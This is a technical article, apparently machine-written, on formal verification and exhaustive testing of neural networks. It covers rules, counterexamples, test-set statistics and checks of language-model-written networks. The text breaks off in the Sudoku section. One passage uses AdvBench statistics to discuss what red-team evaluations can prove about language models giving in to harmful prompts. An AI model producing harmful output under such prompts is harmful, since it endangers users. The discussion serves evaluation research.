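# Exhaustive and formal testing of neural networks against logical rules

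## Rules, input domains and claims about every input

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise statement of what it should do. Engineers have used it on processors, compilers and operating systems. For a neural network, they use it to determine whether the output satisfies a stated rule on every input from a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Alan Turing did early work on both neural networks and verification. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that Turing proposed a simple kind of learning network in 1948 and, a year later, proved that a small program always computes the factorial of its input.

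Most evaluation of neural networks is statistical. Developers train a network on some examples and measure how often it is right on others it hasn't seen (a held-out test). Suppose a network that adds two 8-bit numbers scores 99.9%. There are 65,536 such pairs, so if the true error rate is also 0.1%, the network gets about 66 of them wrong, and developers can't tell from the score which ones. The claim that the network is right on all 65,536 pairs is different, because a single wrong pair refutes it and no score on a sample that leaves some pairs out can establish it.

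In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave 220 long sums and multiplications to ten language models. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 217 right. Its three errors, on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, were complete answers in the same form as the correct ones, so a user could not have spotted them without redoing the sum. Mohsenvand's own system, a small vision-language model that does pencil-and-paper arithmetic on a drawn sheet, got all 220 right. That alone would be only a slightly better score on the same sample. But at each step the model receives only three cells of the sheet and the name of the operation, which leaves 2,446 possible inputs. Mohsenvand ran the model on all of them, and it got every one right. This shows that the system is correct on sums of every length, given a proof that correct steps produce a correct calculation and assuming that the ordinary program around the model works correctly.

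### A network as a function

A feedforward network is a function that computes in layers. The first layer takes the input numbers, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it, with no loops. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total z. In this literature that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so a proof about the network is a proof about one specific formula. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

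A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

The network has two inputs, two ReLU units with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no biases, and an output that adds the two units.

### What a rule is

A rule, or specification, is a precise statement of what the output must be, or must satisfy, for each input in a domain. The general form is

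for all x in X, P(x, f(x))

Here X is the domain, the set of inputs for which the rule is claimed to hold, and P is a condition that is true or false of an input together with its output. Albarghouthi splits the rule into a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes the rule as an implication, where if the input meets φ, the output meets ψ. In both versions, the condition on the input only defines the domain.

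P takes x as well as f(x) because the permitted output often depends on the input. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a language for writing such rules and gives the example of a car controller that receives the current and previous readings of a position sensor and outputs a velocity y. Whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, y + 2 × current − previous must stay strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The permitted range for y therefore shifts with the readings.

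A counterexample is an input in the domain on which the network breaks the rule. Take the function x + 1, the domain of all x up to 0.1, and the rule that the output is at most 1. Albarghouthi's counterexample is x = 0.1, which gives 1.1. Verification tools mostly work by looking for such an input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes this as checking whether some x in the domain X violates the rule. If none can exist, the rule holds. The file given to the tool describes a counterexample, so the verdict "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means the rule holds.

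A proof that a network follows a rule covers only inputs within the rule's domain. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks directly, without training, and then proved many of the networks exact. One takes a date and returns the day of the week. After they corrected one constant, it was right on every date from 1600 to 2399. If a user enters an impossible date, the network still returns a weekday, with no warning.

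### Three kinds of rule

The strongest rules fix the output exactly, as the weekday rule does. Albarghouthi calls this functional correctness and thinks it is unrealistic for deep learning, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. That still seems right for cats, but the correct output is well defined for arithmetic, calendars and checksums, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of their 15 networks exact on stated domains.

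A safety bound is a rule that directly limits a network's output, even where nobody can define the right answer. One much-studied network helps aircraft avoid collisions by scoring each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. Under one rule, which Albarghouthi quotes, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 when the network's own aircraft is flying fast and the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away. The network's aircraft could still swerve without breaking this rule, because another manoeuvre could score even lower.

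Local robustness is the most popular way to limit the input domain. It requires a classifier to give the same answer for every input within a given distance ε of one example, such as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. It is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the task. However, unless the rule also names the correct class, a network can satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer for all of these inputs.

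Monotonicity also limits the network's output, but the limit is the same network's output for another input. In a model of house prices, a larger floor area should never lower the predicted price, so f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′.

A rule can also relate two outputs, and symmetry is the simplest case. The steering network in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) must steer equally far the other way when it receives the mirror image of a scene. It computes tanh(0.5 × (f(scene) − f(mirror image))), and swapping the scene with its mirror image flips the sign of that expression, so the rule holds by construction. The example network is symmetric too. Swapping x₁ and x₂ only exchanges its two ReLU terms, so f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₂, x₁) for every pair of numbers.

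Consistency under negation is a rule that relates the answers to two questions. The probability a model gives that a statement is true and the probability it gives that the statement is false should sum to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two systems on 480 such pairs of questions. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, the sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.293 when the probability was read from its first output token, and in 196 of the pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. Relational rules like this one can be checked without an answer key. The averages describe a sample of questions, but each violation is a counterexample to the claim that the model follows the rule on every input.

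Wurm shows that monotonicity, a rule about pairs of inputs, can be reduced to an ordinary rule about a single input. The method places two copies of the network side by side, feeds x to one and x′ to the other, and treats them as one larger network whose input is the pair. This doubles the number of input variables the checker must handle. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast local robustness, which compares a varying input with one fixed example, with global robustness, where both inputs range over the whole domain and the outputs must stay close whenever the inputs are close.

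### Four runs and a square

For example, the domain could be the four possible pairs of binary inputs, and the rule could be that f computes exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

| x₁ | x₂ | relu(x₁ − x₂) | relu(x₂ − x₁) | f(x₁, x₂) | exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

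The table lists all four inputs in the domain, so it is an exhaustive check and a complete proof. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a two-input binary network and a model meant to reproduce it. Agreement on all four inputs is a complete check, while agreement on only three would have been a sample. A computer also stores every number in the table exactly, so rounding cannot make the computed sums differ from those on paper.

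Now keep the network and change the domain to the unit square, where x₁ and x₂ can be any numbers from 0 to 1. Does f stay at or below 1? The four runs above are four corners of the square, and a million more runs would be a million more points. To see why runs alone cannot settle it, add a spike to the network:

g(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) + 20 × [relu(x₁ − 0.3) − 2 relu(x₁ − 0.4) + relu(x₁ − 0.5)]

The part in brackets is zero unless x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.5. So g agrees with f at all four corners and still computes exclusive-or there, but g(0.4, 0.4) = 2. For any finite list of test points, a narrow enough spike fits between them. A network with that spike breaks the rule but gives the same results on the list as f, which obeys it. Determining whether a network obeys the rule on every input therefore requires using its weights.

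A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so the square contains finitely many inputs, but testing them all is still impractical. The common 32-bit format has about 1.07 billion numbers from 0 to 1, which makes some 10¹⁸ pairs, or 36 years of work at a billion runs a second. Because the set of inputs depends on the number format, a domain needs a number system. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the new version of the standard language for posing verification questions, requires users to choose one. Many solvers treat the network as a function on real numbers although the machine rounds, so a user who picks the type "real" accepts that the proof may not carry over to the network as it runs on the machine.

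### Sound, complete, certified

A checker is sound if it never declares a rule proved when a counterexample exists. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a small network whose output is 22.1 at the point (0.4, −0.6). This point is a counterexample to the rule that the output is never positive when both inputs are between −1 and 1, so a sound checker cannot declare that rule proved. A checker is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the rule or finds a counterexample. The two properties are independent. For example, a program that always replies "unknown" is sound but not complete.

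Many practical tools are sound and incomplete. They compute a range that is guaranteed to contain the true outputs but may be wider than necessary. If the whole range obeys the rule, the rule holds. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, and the tool returns "unknown" or raises what Fukuda and colleagues call a false alarm, a supposed counterexample that turns out to obey the rule when they run the network on it. Wurm proves that checking a rule on a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so in practice no known complete method is fast on every network.

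A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than a claim that none exists, because anyone can confirm it by running the network once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards in the field's annual contest. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When tools disagree, the tool that reported a violation must supply the input, and the organisers rerun the network on it. An incorrect "proved" verdict could still go undetected if no other tool found the counterexample.

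The remedy is a certificate, a record that lets someone else confirm that the rule holds on the whole domain. The exclusive-or table is such a certificate. For larger networks, *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that the solver write out its proof using exact fractions, so that a much simpler program can check each step and nobody has to trust the solver.

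### Logical robustness, and ways to cover a domain

A network is logically robust with respect to a rule if it follows the rule wherever the rule applies, including on rare and unfamiliar inputs. *RobustLR* (2022) uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean that a language model reasons consistently when someone rewords a problem in logically equivalent terms or changes an "and" to an "or". Rare inputs are especially important in the broader sense. For example, the weekday rule applies to all 292,194 dates from 1600 through 2399, including the only two that are a 29 February in a century year, in 1600 and 2000. A random sample of a thousand dates would almost certainly miss both.

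The method for checking such corner cases depends mostly on the size and shape of the domain. If the domain is small and finite, one can run the network on every input, as the hidden tests in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) do for up to 65,536 input words. If it is finite but huge, one may be able to group inputs that lead to the same internal state. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked a card-number checksum for all 10¹⁶ strings of digits this way, by following 145 states. Inputs of unlimited length need a proof by induction, in which a finite check covers every possible step, as in Mohsenvand's arithmetic. Continuous domains such as the unit square need a solver or bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer for a whole set of inputs. An explanation of how the network works can sometimes shorten the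 proof.

When all of these methods are impractical, testers can still choose their inputs systematically. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reviews schemes that divide the input space into regions or work through combinations of conditions. These schemes leave most individual inputs untested. Developers can also train the network to obey the rule, which makes it more likely to do so and, with some training methods, makes a proof easier to find.

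## What a held-out test set shows and what it misses

If a network gets every input in a held-out test set right, its estimated failure rate is zero, but its true failure rate can still be higher. A simple probability calculation gives an upper limit on the true rate.

### The limit after n clean tests

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of inputs and a tester draws n inputs independently. Each draw passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest p left is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or

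p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper limit is close to 3/n. It is about 1% after 300 tests without a failure, and about 0.03% after 10,000.

Even a 0.03% error rate means many wrong answers on a large domain. The card-number checksum that Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked has 10¹⁶ possible strings. If a tester draws 10,000 of them uniformly at random and the network gets them all right, the upper limit on its error rate is still 0.03%, or about 3 trillion strings. To lower the limit to one wrong string, the tester would need 3 × 10¹⁶ draws with no errors, which is three times the number of possible strings.

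Even this limit can be wrong, because a network with a higher failure rate has a small chance (below 5%) of passing every test. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation, contrasts this uncertainty with the absolute proofs that solvers give, and argues that regulators must explicitly allow for it. Its method uses a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which can greatly overstate the failure rate. For 10,000 tests with no failures, it gives a limit of 1.2%, about 40 times the one above.

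*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) applies the 3/n limit to ordinary programs. To show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs, a tester needs about three billion clean runs. A partial proof can reduce this number. If a solver proves the program correct everywhere except in a region that receives one input in a thousand, the tester can draw every test from that region and needs only about three million clean runs. The calculation assumes that the tester knows how often each kind of input occurs in use.

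### The chance of hitting a rare failure

If K of the N inputs in a domain are counterexamples, n uniform random draws hit at least one with probability

1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nK/N)

If the tester never draws the same input twice, the exact probability is 1 − C(N − K, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The two formulas differ noticeably only when n is a sizeable share of N.

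For example, if a network that computes weekdays is wrong only on 29 February 1600 and 29 February 2000, a thousand random tests have a 0.7% chance of catching either error. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 227,000 different dates, which is 78% of the domain, so it would be simpler to test every date.

The same arithmetic shows when a modest test set is enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to get a language model to produce something harmful. A model that gives in to one prompt in a hundred has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. The chance rises to 59% for a model that gives in to one in a thousand, and to 95% at one in ten thousand. Passing every prompt is therefore strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

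### What the formula assumes

The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two. All the failures could lie in a region that the test almost never samples but where almost all user inputs fall. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers type.

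The test prompts must also be drawn independently. Benchmark developers often write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that gets one variant right tends to get the others right. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur calculates that 100 prompts carry about as much information as 29 independent ones.

Finally, the developers must not have used the test set to build or choose the network. A lookup table that stores the answers to 10,000 test inputs would pass all 10,000 and could be wrong on everything else. Picking the network with the best test results from several candidates also makes the result misleading, though less severely. If twenty networks all have a failure rate right at the 95% limit, and each gets its own fresh test, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows no failures. A related problem arises when a tester keeps checking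 the results and stops once they seem good enough, because ordinary confidence intervals then lose their stated reliability. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for testing the compilers that optimise networks before they run, uses intervals that stay valid however often the tester checks.

### What only a test set can measure

A test set still works when nobody can write a rule, as with recognising cats, because it needs only examples with answers. People can label ten thousand photographs, and the network's score on them measures how well it does on real photographs.

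A test set also measures how often a network fails, which a counterexample does not. Ray and Thakkar give the example of an aircraft terrain warning system that sounds too late for one combination of altitude, descent rate and distance to the ground. The counterexample proves the fault exists, but a certification authority also needs to know how often aircraft meet those conditions.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that AI research relies too heavily on average performance and should aim for exact learning, which means being right on every input. It says the need is greatest in engineering, mathematics and science. That is plausible, but the argument is much weaker for photographs.

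### Perfect scores and fuller checks

Where a rule exists, researchers can compare a test score with a fuller check. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) did this for nine small tasks in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*. For each task, they trained 240 transformer programs and selected the best. A transformer program is a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with restrictions that let researchers convert it into readable Python code after training.

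To check a program, they encoded it and the rule as logical constraints and used Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for an input that breaks the rule. They accepted a counterexample only if the Python program gave a wrong answer when run on it. For some programs, they instead ran the program on every possible input. In one case, the solver took 100 minutes on lists of six numbers and had not finished lists of seven after eight hours, so they ran the program on all 279,936 lists of seven.

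Only two of the nine selected programs, for histogram and sorting, scored 100% on their test sets, and both had counterexamples. The histogram program replaces each number in a list with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. Given seven 4s, it returned seven 6s instead of seven 7s. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly but could only give answers found in the training data, where no list had needed a seven.

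Lee and colleagues then ran a second histogram model, of the same design, on all 335,922 lists of one to seven numbers drawn from six values. It was wrong on 42 lists, each containing a number that occurred six or seven times. By the formula above, a uniform random sample of 2,000 lists has a 78% chance of missing all 42. After Lee and colleagues added more lists with high counts to the training data and retrained, all five new models got every list right.

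Sorting was harder to repair. Ordinary training left between 4 and 20 wrong answers among the 19,530 possible lists, depending on the random seed. Lee and colleagues tried six changes to the training data and trained five models with each. Only one of the 30 models sorted every list correctly. If they had picked the best model by its score on a test set, that score would have been suspect. The exhaustive check avoids this problem because it covers every list, no matter how many models they tried first. It shows that this one model is correct on the whole domain, though the training method is clearly unreliable.

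The table shows the share of complete answers that the first selected models and the final models got right, along with the result of the fuller check.

| Task | First model | Final model | Fuller check of the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | no error on 335,922 lists |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | no error on 19,530 lists |
| Double histogram (how many values share each count) | 97.5% | 100% | no error on lists of up to seven numbers |
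| Reversal | 99.8% | 99.8% | turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3 |
| Brackets, one type | 98.6% | 98.6% | wrong on a string of 15 brackets |
| Brackets, two types | 95.8% | 96.5% | wrong on a string of 15 brackets |
| Ranking by frequency | 16.5% | 57.6% | ranks 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 as 4, 1, 1 |
| Addition | 2.7% | 76.3% | 19 + 22 = 31 |
| Addition with position hints | 39.7% | 84.2% | 9 + 99 = 107 |

In the last six rows, the test set had already revealed errors, so the check added only specific examples. It made the most difference for the first histogram and sorting programs, whose perfect test scores gave no reason to look further. The choice of score also matters. Earlier work on these programs reported the share of output symbols that were correct. The first addition model scored 75% on that measure but got fewer than 3% of sums completely right.

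An error-free test was better evidence of correctness in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026). The experiment trained small networks on relations in family trees and graphs, such as whether a person has a sister or whether a point has exactly one outgoing edge. A checker then extracted a logical formula from each network and tried to prove that the formula matches the intended rule on structures of every size. Of 140 training runs, 108 ended with no errors on the validation and test sets. The checker proved 96 of these networks correct and was inconclusive about the other 12.

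At least two of the 12 were wrong. They were meant to find points with one or two outgoing edges, but they also required the graph to contain at least one point that was not red. They therefore failed on all-red graphs, and the test data had not revealed this. Most networks with clean tests were right, but the tests alone could not show which ones were wrong.

### Faults that random tests miss

To measure how often random tests miss a known fault, Bhattacharjee and colleagues damaged networks on purpose, a technique called mutation testing. They made 200 copies of each of four networks that they had proved exact. In each copy they changed one parameter by setting it to zero, adding or subtracting 1, or reversing its sign. Some changes affect no answer, but the certificates showed that 567 of the 800 copies gave a wrong answer on at least one input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tested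 each faulty copy on 20,000 random inputs.

| Network | Faulty copies | Missed by 20,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Network routing | 158 | 29 |
| Card-number checksum | 51 | 12 |
| Total | 567 | 42 (7.4%) |

The routing network chooses an exit for each 32-bit address by its leading bits, and a route that specifies the first 20 bits matches about one address in a million. If a changed weight breaks only that route, 20,000 random addresses have about a 2% chance of including one that matches it. The arithmetic unit has far fewer possible inputs, and random tests caught every fault in it.

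These faults are artificial, and training may produce different ones, so the 7.4% is not a reliable general rate. The spread from 0% to 24% is probably more informative, because it shows that the same number of tests can be enough for one network and too few for another.

### Outside the range of the data

The failures so far were all on inputs that the test could have drawn. A test set can also leave out a whole part of the domain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their written networks with networks of the same architectures, in some cases four times as wide, trained on examples.

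Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained neural networks to read Roman numerals. Networks trained on a random half of the numerals from 1 to 3,999 got 95.8 to 97.3% of the other half right. The researchers then trained networks only on numerals below 1,000. With the settings they chose, a trial network got all 99 held-out numerals from that range right, but the three final networks got every numeral from 1,000 to 3,999 wrong. Below 1,000, the letter M occurs only in CM, so the networks had never seen a numeral that begins with M.

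The weekday networks learned from dates between 1900 and 2099. In the trial run, the chosen settings gave 100% accuracy on 7,000 held-out dates from those two centuries. On the other six centuries in the domain, the final networks scored between 6.7% and 15.4%, about what guessing would give (one in seven, or 14.3%). In a third task, networks had to find the distance from each cell of a maze to the goal. Those trained on mazes of up to 10 × 10 cells got at least 98.6% of cells right at that size, but at most 0.15% at 30 × 30.

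A larger test set from the training range would not have revealed any of this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a general argument, known as non-identifiability. Take two rules, r and s, that agree on every input from 0 to a but differ beyond some larger number. Any training set drawn from 0 to a has the same answers under both rules, so a training program without randomness returns the same network h in both cases. At any input x where the rules differ,

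|h(x) − r(x)| + |h(x) − s(x)| ≥ |r(x) − s(x)|

so h is off by at least half the difference on one of them. If training is random, the same holds for the average error. A held-out test from 0 to a also has the same answers under both rules, so it cannot tell them apart either.

For example, suppose one tax schedule charges 35% on all income above $500,000, and another is the same up to $624,000 but charges 37% beyond it. At an income of $1,624,000, they differ by $20,000. A network trained only on incomes up to $500,000 would get the same data from both schedules, so its prediction at $1,624,000 must be wrong by at least $10,000 under one of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied nine networks trained on the 2024 US schedule up to $500,000. All nine underestimated the tax on higher incomes, by about $30,800 on average.

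They also prove that if an input unit is always zero in the training data, its weights have no effect on the training error, so the common training methods leave them at their random starting values or shrink them. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't change this. In one version of the weekday network, the input units for the first two digits of other centuries' years are always zero in training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a version that received the century as a single number, which was not always zero, did even worse (0.6 to 2.9%).

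The non-identifiability argument shows that the data alone cannot determine how a network behaves outside the training range, not that networks always fail there. The design of the network can still favour the right rule, as it did for Hara and Watanabe, who proved 96 networks correct on structures of every size after training them on examples with at most 40 objects. They needed the proof to establish this, because any test set covers only some sizes.

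### Better-chosen test inputs

A better test set can avoid some of these weaknesses if the tester includes cases where the network is likely to fail. For example, a handful of numerals above 1000 would have exposed the errors in the Roman-numeral networks.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives a more detailed case. The networks play an invented game in which two cutoffs divide boards into low, neutral and high. They must predict the probabilities for the next board, which depend on the most recent board that was not neutral. On ordinary games, their average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit for passing. On sequences that Tsiokos constructed to test memory, their probabilities were off by as much as 0.25, though the limit was 0.02, and a predictor that ignored the past did better.

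Tsiokos also ran three related networks on all 24,435 possible boards. Together they put 473 boards in the wrong category, and 433 of these errors were on the 930 boards closest to a cutoff. A tester who draws 100 boards at random has a 21% chance of including at least one of the 58 that the best network misclassified. If the tester draws the 100 from the boards near a cutoff, the chance is 99.8%.

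Kaur makes the same point about tests of language models with illustrative numbers. Suppose an expert's attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no unsafe response, when an unsafe model responds unsafely to one prompt in a thousand and a safe model to one in two thousand.

The tester has to guess where the failures are. Lee and colleagues' first attempt to repair sorting corrected every list of six identical numbers, the kind of failure they had targeted, but it raised the average number of wrong lists from 11 to 48. On a test set built around the known failure, the repair would have looked completely successful. For the card-number checksum, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried a purpose-built set of 40,000 numbers, which missed 11 of the 51 faulty networks, while 20,000 random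 strings missed 12. Covering arrays, which include every combination of a few factors, reduce the guesswork but don't remove it.

Choosing inputs also changes what the score means. Tsiokos's best network got about 6% of the boards near a cutoff wrong, compared with 0.24% of all boards, so a tester who reported the first figure as the overall failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about 25. The 3/n limit likewise applies only to the region the tester sampled. A tester who knows how often each region occurs in use can weight the results accordingly, but for inputs that come from the public, those frequencies are only estimates.

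## Checking every input of a finite domain

The simplest exhaustive check is enumeration, in which a program runs the network on every input in the domain and checks each output against the rule. It works on any network because it uses only inputs and outputs. Its running time is the number of inputs multiplied by the time for one run.

One of the networks Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked is an arithmetic unit that performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers. It has 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 possible inputs, and checking all of them took 4.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. Adding one bit to each number multiplies the work by four. At the same speed, checking a unit for 16-bit numbers would take about three and a half days, and checking one for 32-bit numbers would take about 40 million years.

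Some experiments cover a whole domain without presenting the result as a proof. In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers below p and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Researchers use this task to study grokking, where a network first memorises its training pairs and only much later gets the others right. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses p = 97, which gives 9,409 pairs, training on 1,882 and testing on the other 7,527. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), the latter with p = 113, also hold out every pair not used for training.

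The test score in these experiments is therefore an exact count, and a network that gets every pair in both sets right is correct on the whole domain. The score has to be exactly 100%, though. One wrong pair out of 7,527 gives a score of 99.99%, which looks like 100% on a graph.

Checking a larger domain requires a reason why the result of one run holds for many inputs. That reason usually comes from the weights, so it helps if the weights are simple.

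### Networks that language models write

Most of the networks in the examples below were not trained. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, by working out what each part of a network should compute and choosing the weights to match. They called this weight-space programming.

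Networks written in this way look very different from trained ones. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network for the game Breakout were nonzero. A trained network for the same game used nearly all of its weights, half of them smaller than about 0.08. Two language models translated Astra's network back into Python code, and the code chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had language models design and write networks for 20 unpublished games. In these networks, which Lehmann calls "programs in network form", 93% of the parameters were zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

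An ordinary program is usually the better choice for such tasks. The strongest language models in Lehmann's study wrote Python programs that solved 97 to 100% of the held-out game levels, while the best of the written networks with a fixed design solved 56%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues agree that a program is simpler when the rule stands alone. They see uses for written networks on hardware that only runs networks, in models that mix learned and exact parts, and as test cases with a known answer. Written networks also do badly on tasks that have no explicit rule. Astra's networks for handwritten digits got about 50% right in Goworek and colleagues' tests, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design.

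Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from 15 written networks. For each one, a language model received a plain-language description of the task and a fixed network design. The table shows how they checked eight of the networks.

| Network | Domain | What the checker went through | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 327,680 inputs | every input | 4.5 s |
| Day of the week | 292,194 dates | every date | 8 s |
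| Roman numerals | 3,999 numerals | every numeral | 0.2 s |
| Network routing | 2³² addresses | 2²⁰ bit patterns | 23 s |
| Card-number checksum | 10¹⁶ strings | 145 states | 0.1 s |
| Sudoku validity | 9⁸¹ filled grids | the weights, against one pattern | under 1 s |
| Chess check | boards with one white king, not next to the black one | one solver proof per king square | 63 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | all games against the network | 1,264 games | under 2 s |

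Four of the other seven networks are also exact. Three of these handle graphs, mazes or DNA of varying size, so proving them exact requires induction. Of the remaining three, one computes tax to within a stated number of dollars, and two perform tasks with no exact answer.

According to the developers' own tests, 14 of the 15 networks were correct at the first attempt. The exception was the day-of-week network, for which the language model had written one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5. This shifted every answer by a day, so testing any single date would have revealed the error. Enumeration was more useful after the correction, because it showed that no other error remained. The proof also doesn't depend on the language model's reliability, since it is about the finished weights.

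### Inputs that the network cannot distinguish

The routing network could receive about 4.3 billion addresses, and running them all at the speed of the actual check would have taken about 26 hours.

The weights make most of this work unnecessary. The network has one input for each of the 32 address bits, and for 12 of them every outgoing weight is exactly zero, so changing those bits has no effect on the rest of the network. The checker therefore needs to run only one address for each pattern of the other 20 bits. This takes 1,048,576 runs, each covering 4,096 addresses.

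The rule must not depend on the same 12 bits either. If a route depended on one of them, two addresses with the same pattern could have different correct exits, and the network would be wrong on at least one. No route in this routing table specifies more than the first 20 bits, so the correct exit is also the same for all 4,096 addresses that share a pattern.

The argument depends on the weights on irrelevant inputs being exactly zero. A trained network usually keeps small weights on these inputs, so the checker would also have to prove that they are too small to change the answer.

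### The card-number checksum, digit by digit

The card-number checksum, known as the Luhn check, catches typing errors. For a 16-digit number it has three steps:

1. Double the first digit, the third digit and every second digit after that.
2. If doubling gives a two-digit number, add its digits, so that 8 becomes 16 and then 7.
3. Add up all 16 results. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

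For example, 4000 0000 0000 0002 is valid, because the 4 doubles to 8 and 8 + 2 = 10.

The network has 160 inputs, ten for each of the 16 positions. At each position, the input that matches the digit is 1 and the other nine are 0. A hidden unit's value before the ReLU is therefore its bias plus 16 weights, one for each digit. A checker can compute this sum one digit at a time. If two beginnings of a string produce the same partial sums in every hidden unit, the network gives the same output for both whenever the same digits follow.

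Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this for dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the results of smaller ones. A state consists of the partial sums in all hidden units together with the true checksum so far, of which only the last digit matters. The checker works as follows:

1. Start with one state, in which the partial sums are the biases and the checksum is 0.
2. From each state, try all ten values of the next digit and update the sums and the checksum.
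3. Merge any new states that agree in everything.
4. After 16 digits, run the rest of the network on each remaining state and compare its answer with the checksum.

The checker tracks the true checksum because a faulty network could produce the same sums for a valid string and an invalid one. The network would then give both strings the same answer, so one of them would be a counterexample.

In this network, the active hidden units all compute the same sum S, the checksum total, and differ only in their biases. Each possible value of S is one state. After one digit, S ranges from 0 to 9, which gives 10 states, and each further digit adds nine more. After 16 digits, S ranges from 0 to 144, which gives the 145 states. The checker extends a state by one digit 10,960 times in total, whereas plain enumeration would need 10¹⁶ runs.

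The network must then answer "valid" for the 15 totals 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 140, and "invalid" for the other 130. It can do this with spikes like the one added to the exclusive-or network earlier. For example,

relu(S − 9) − 2 relu(S − 10) + relu(S − 11)

is 1 if S = 10 and 0 for every other whole number.

Dynamic programming helps only if many states merge. Trained weights typically have many digits after the point, so two different beginnings would almost never give identical sums in all the hidden units, and the number of states would grow about tenfold with each digit. (The networks trained on this checksum never got beyond guessing, so there was nothing to certify.)

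### One pattern of weights, checked once

The Sudoku network decides whether a filled grid is valid, which means that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. There are 9⁸¹ filled grids, about 2 × 10⁷⁷. The network has 243 hidden units, one for each digit in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Each unit computes

relu(1 − c)

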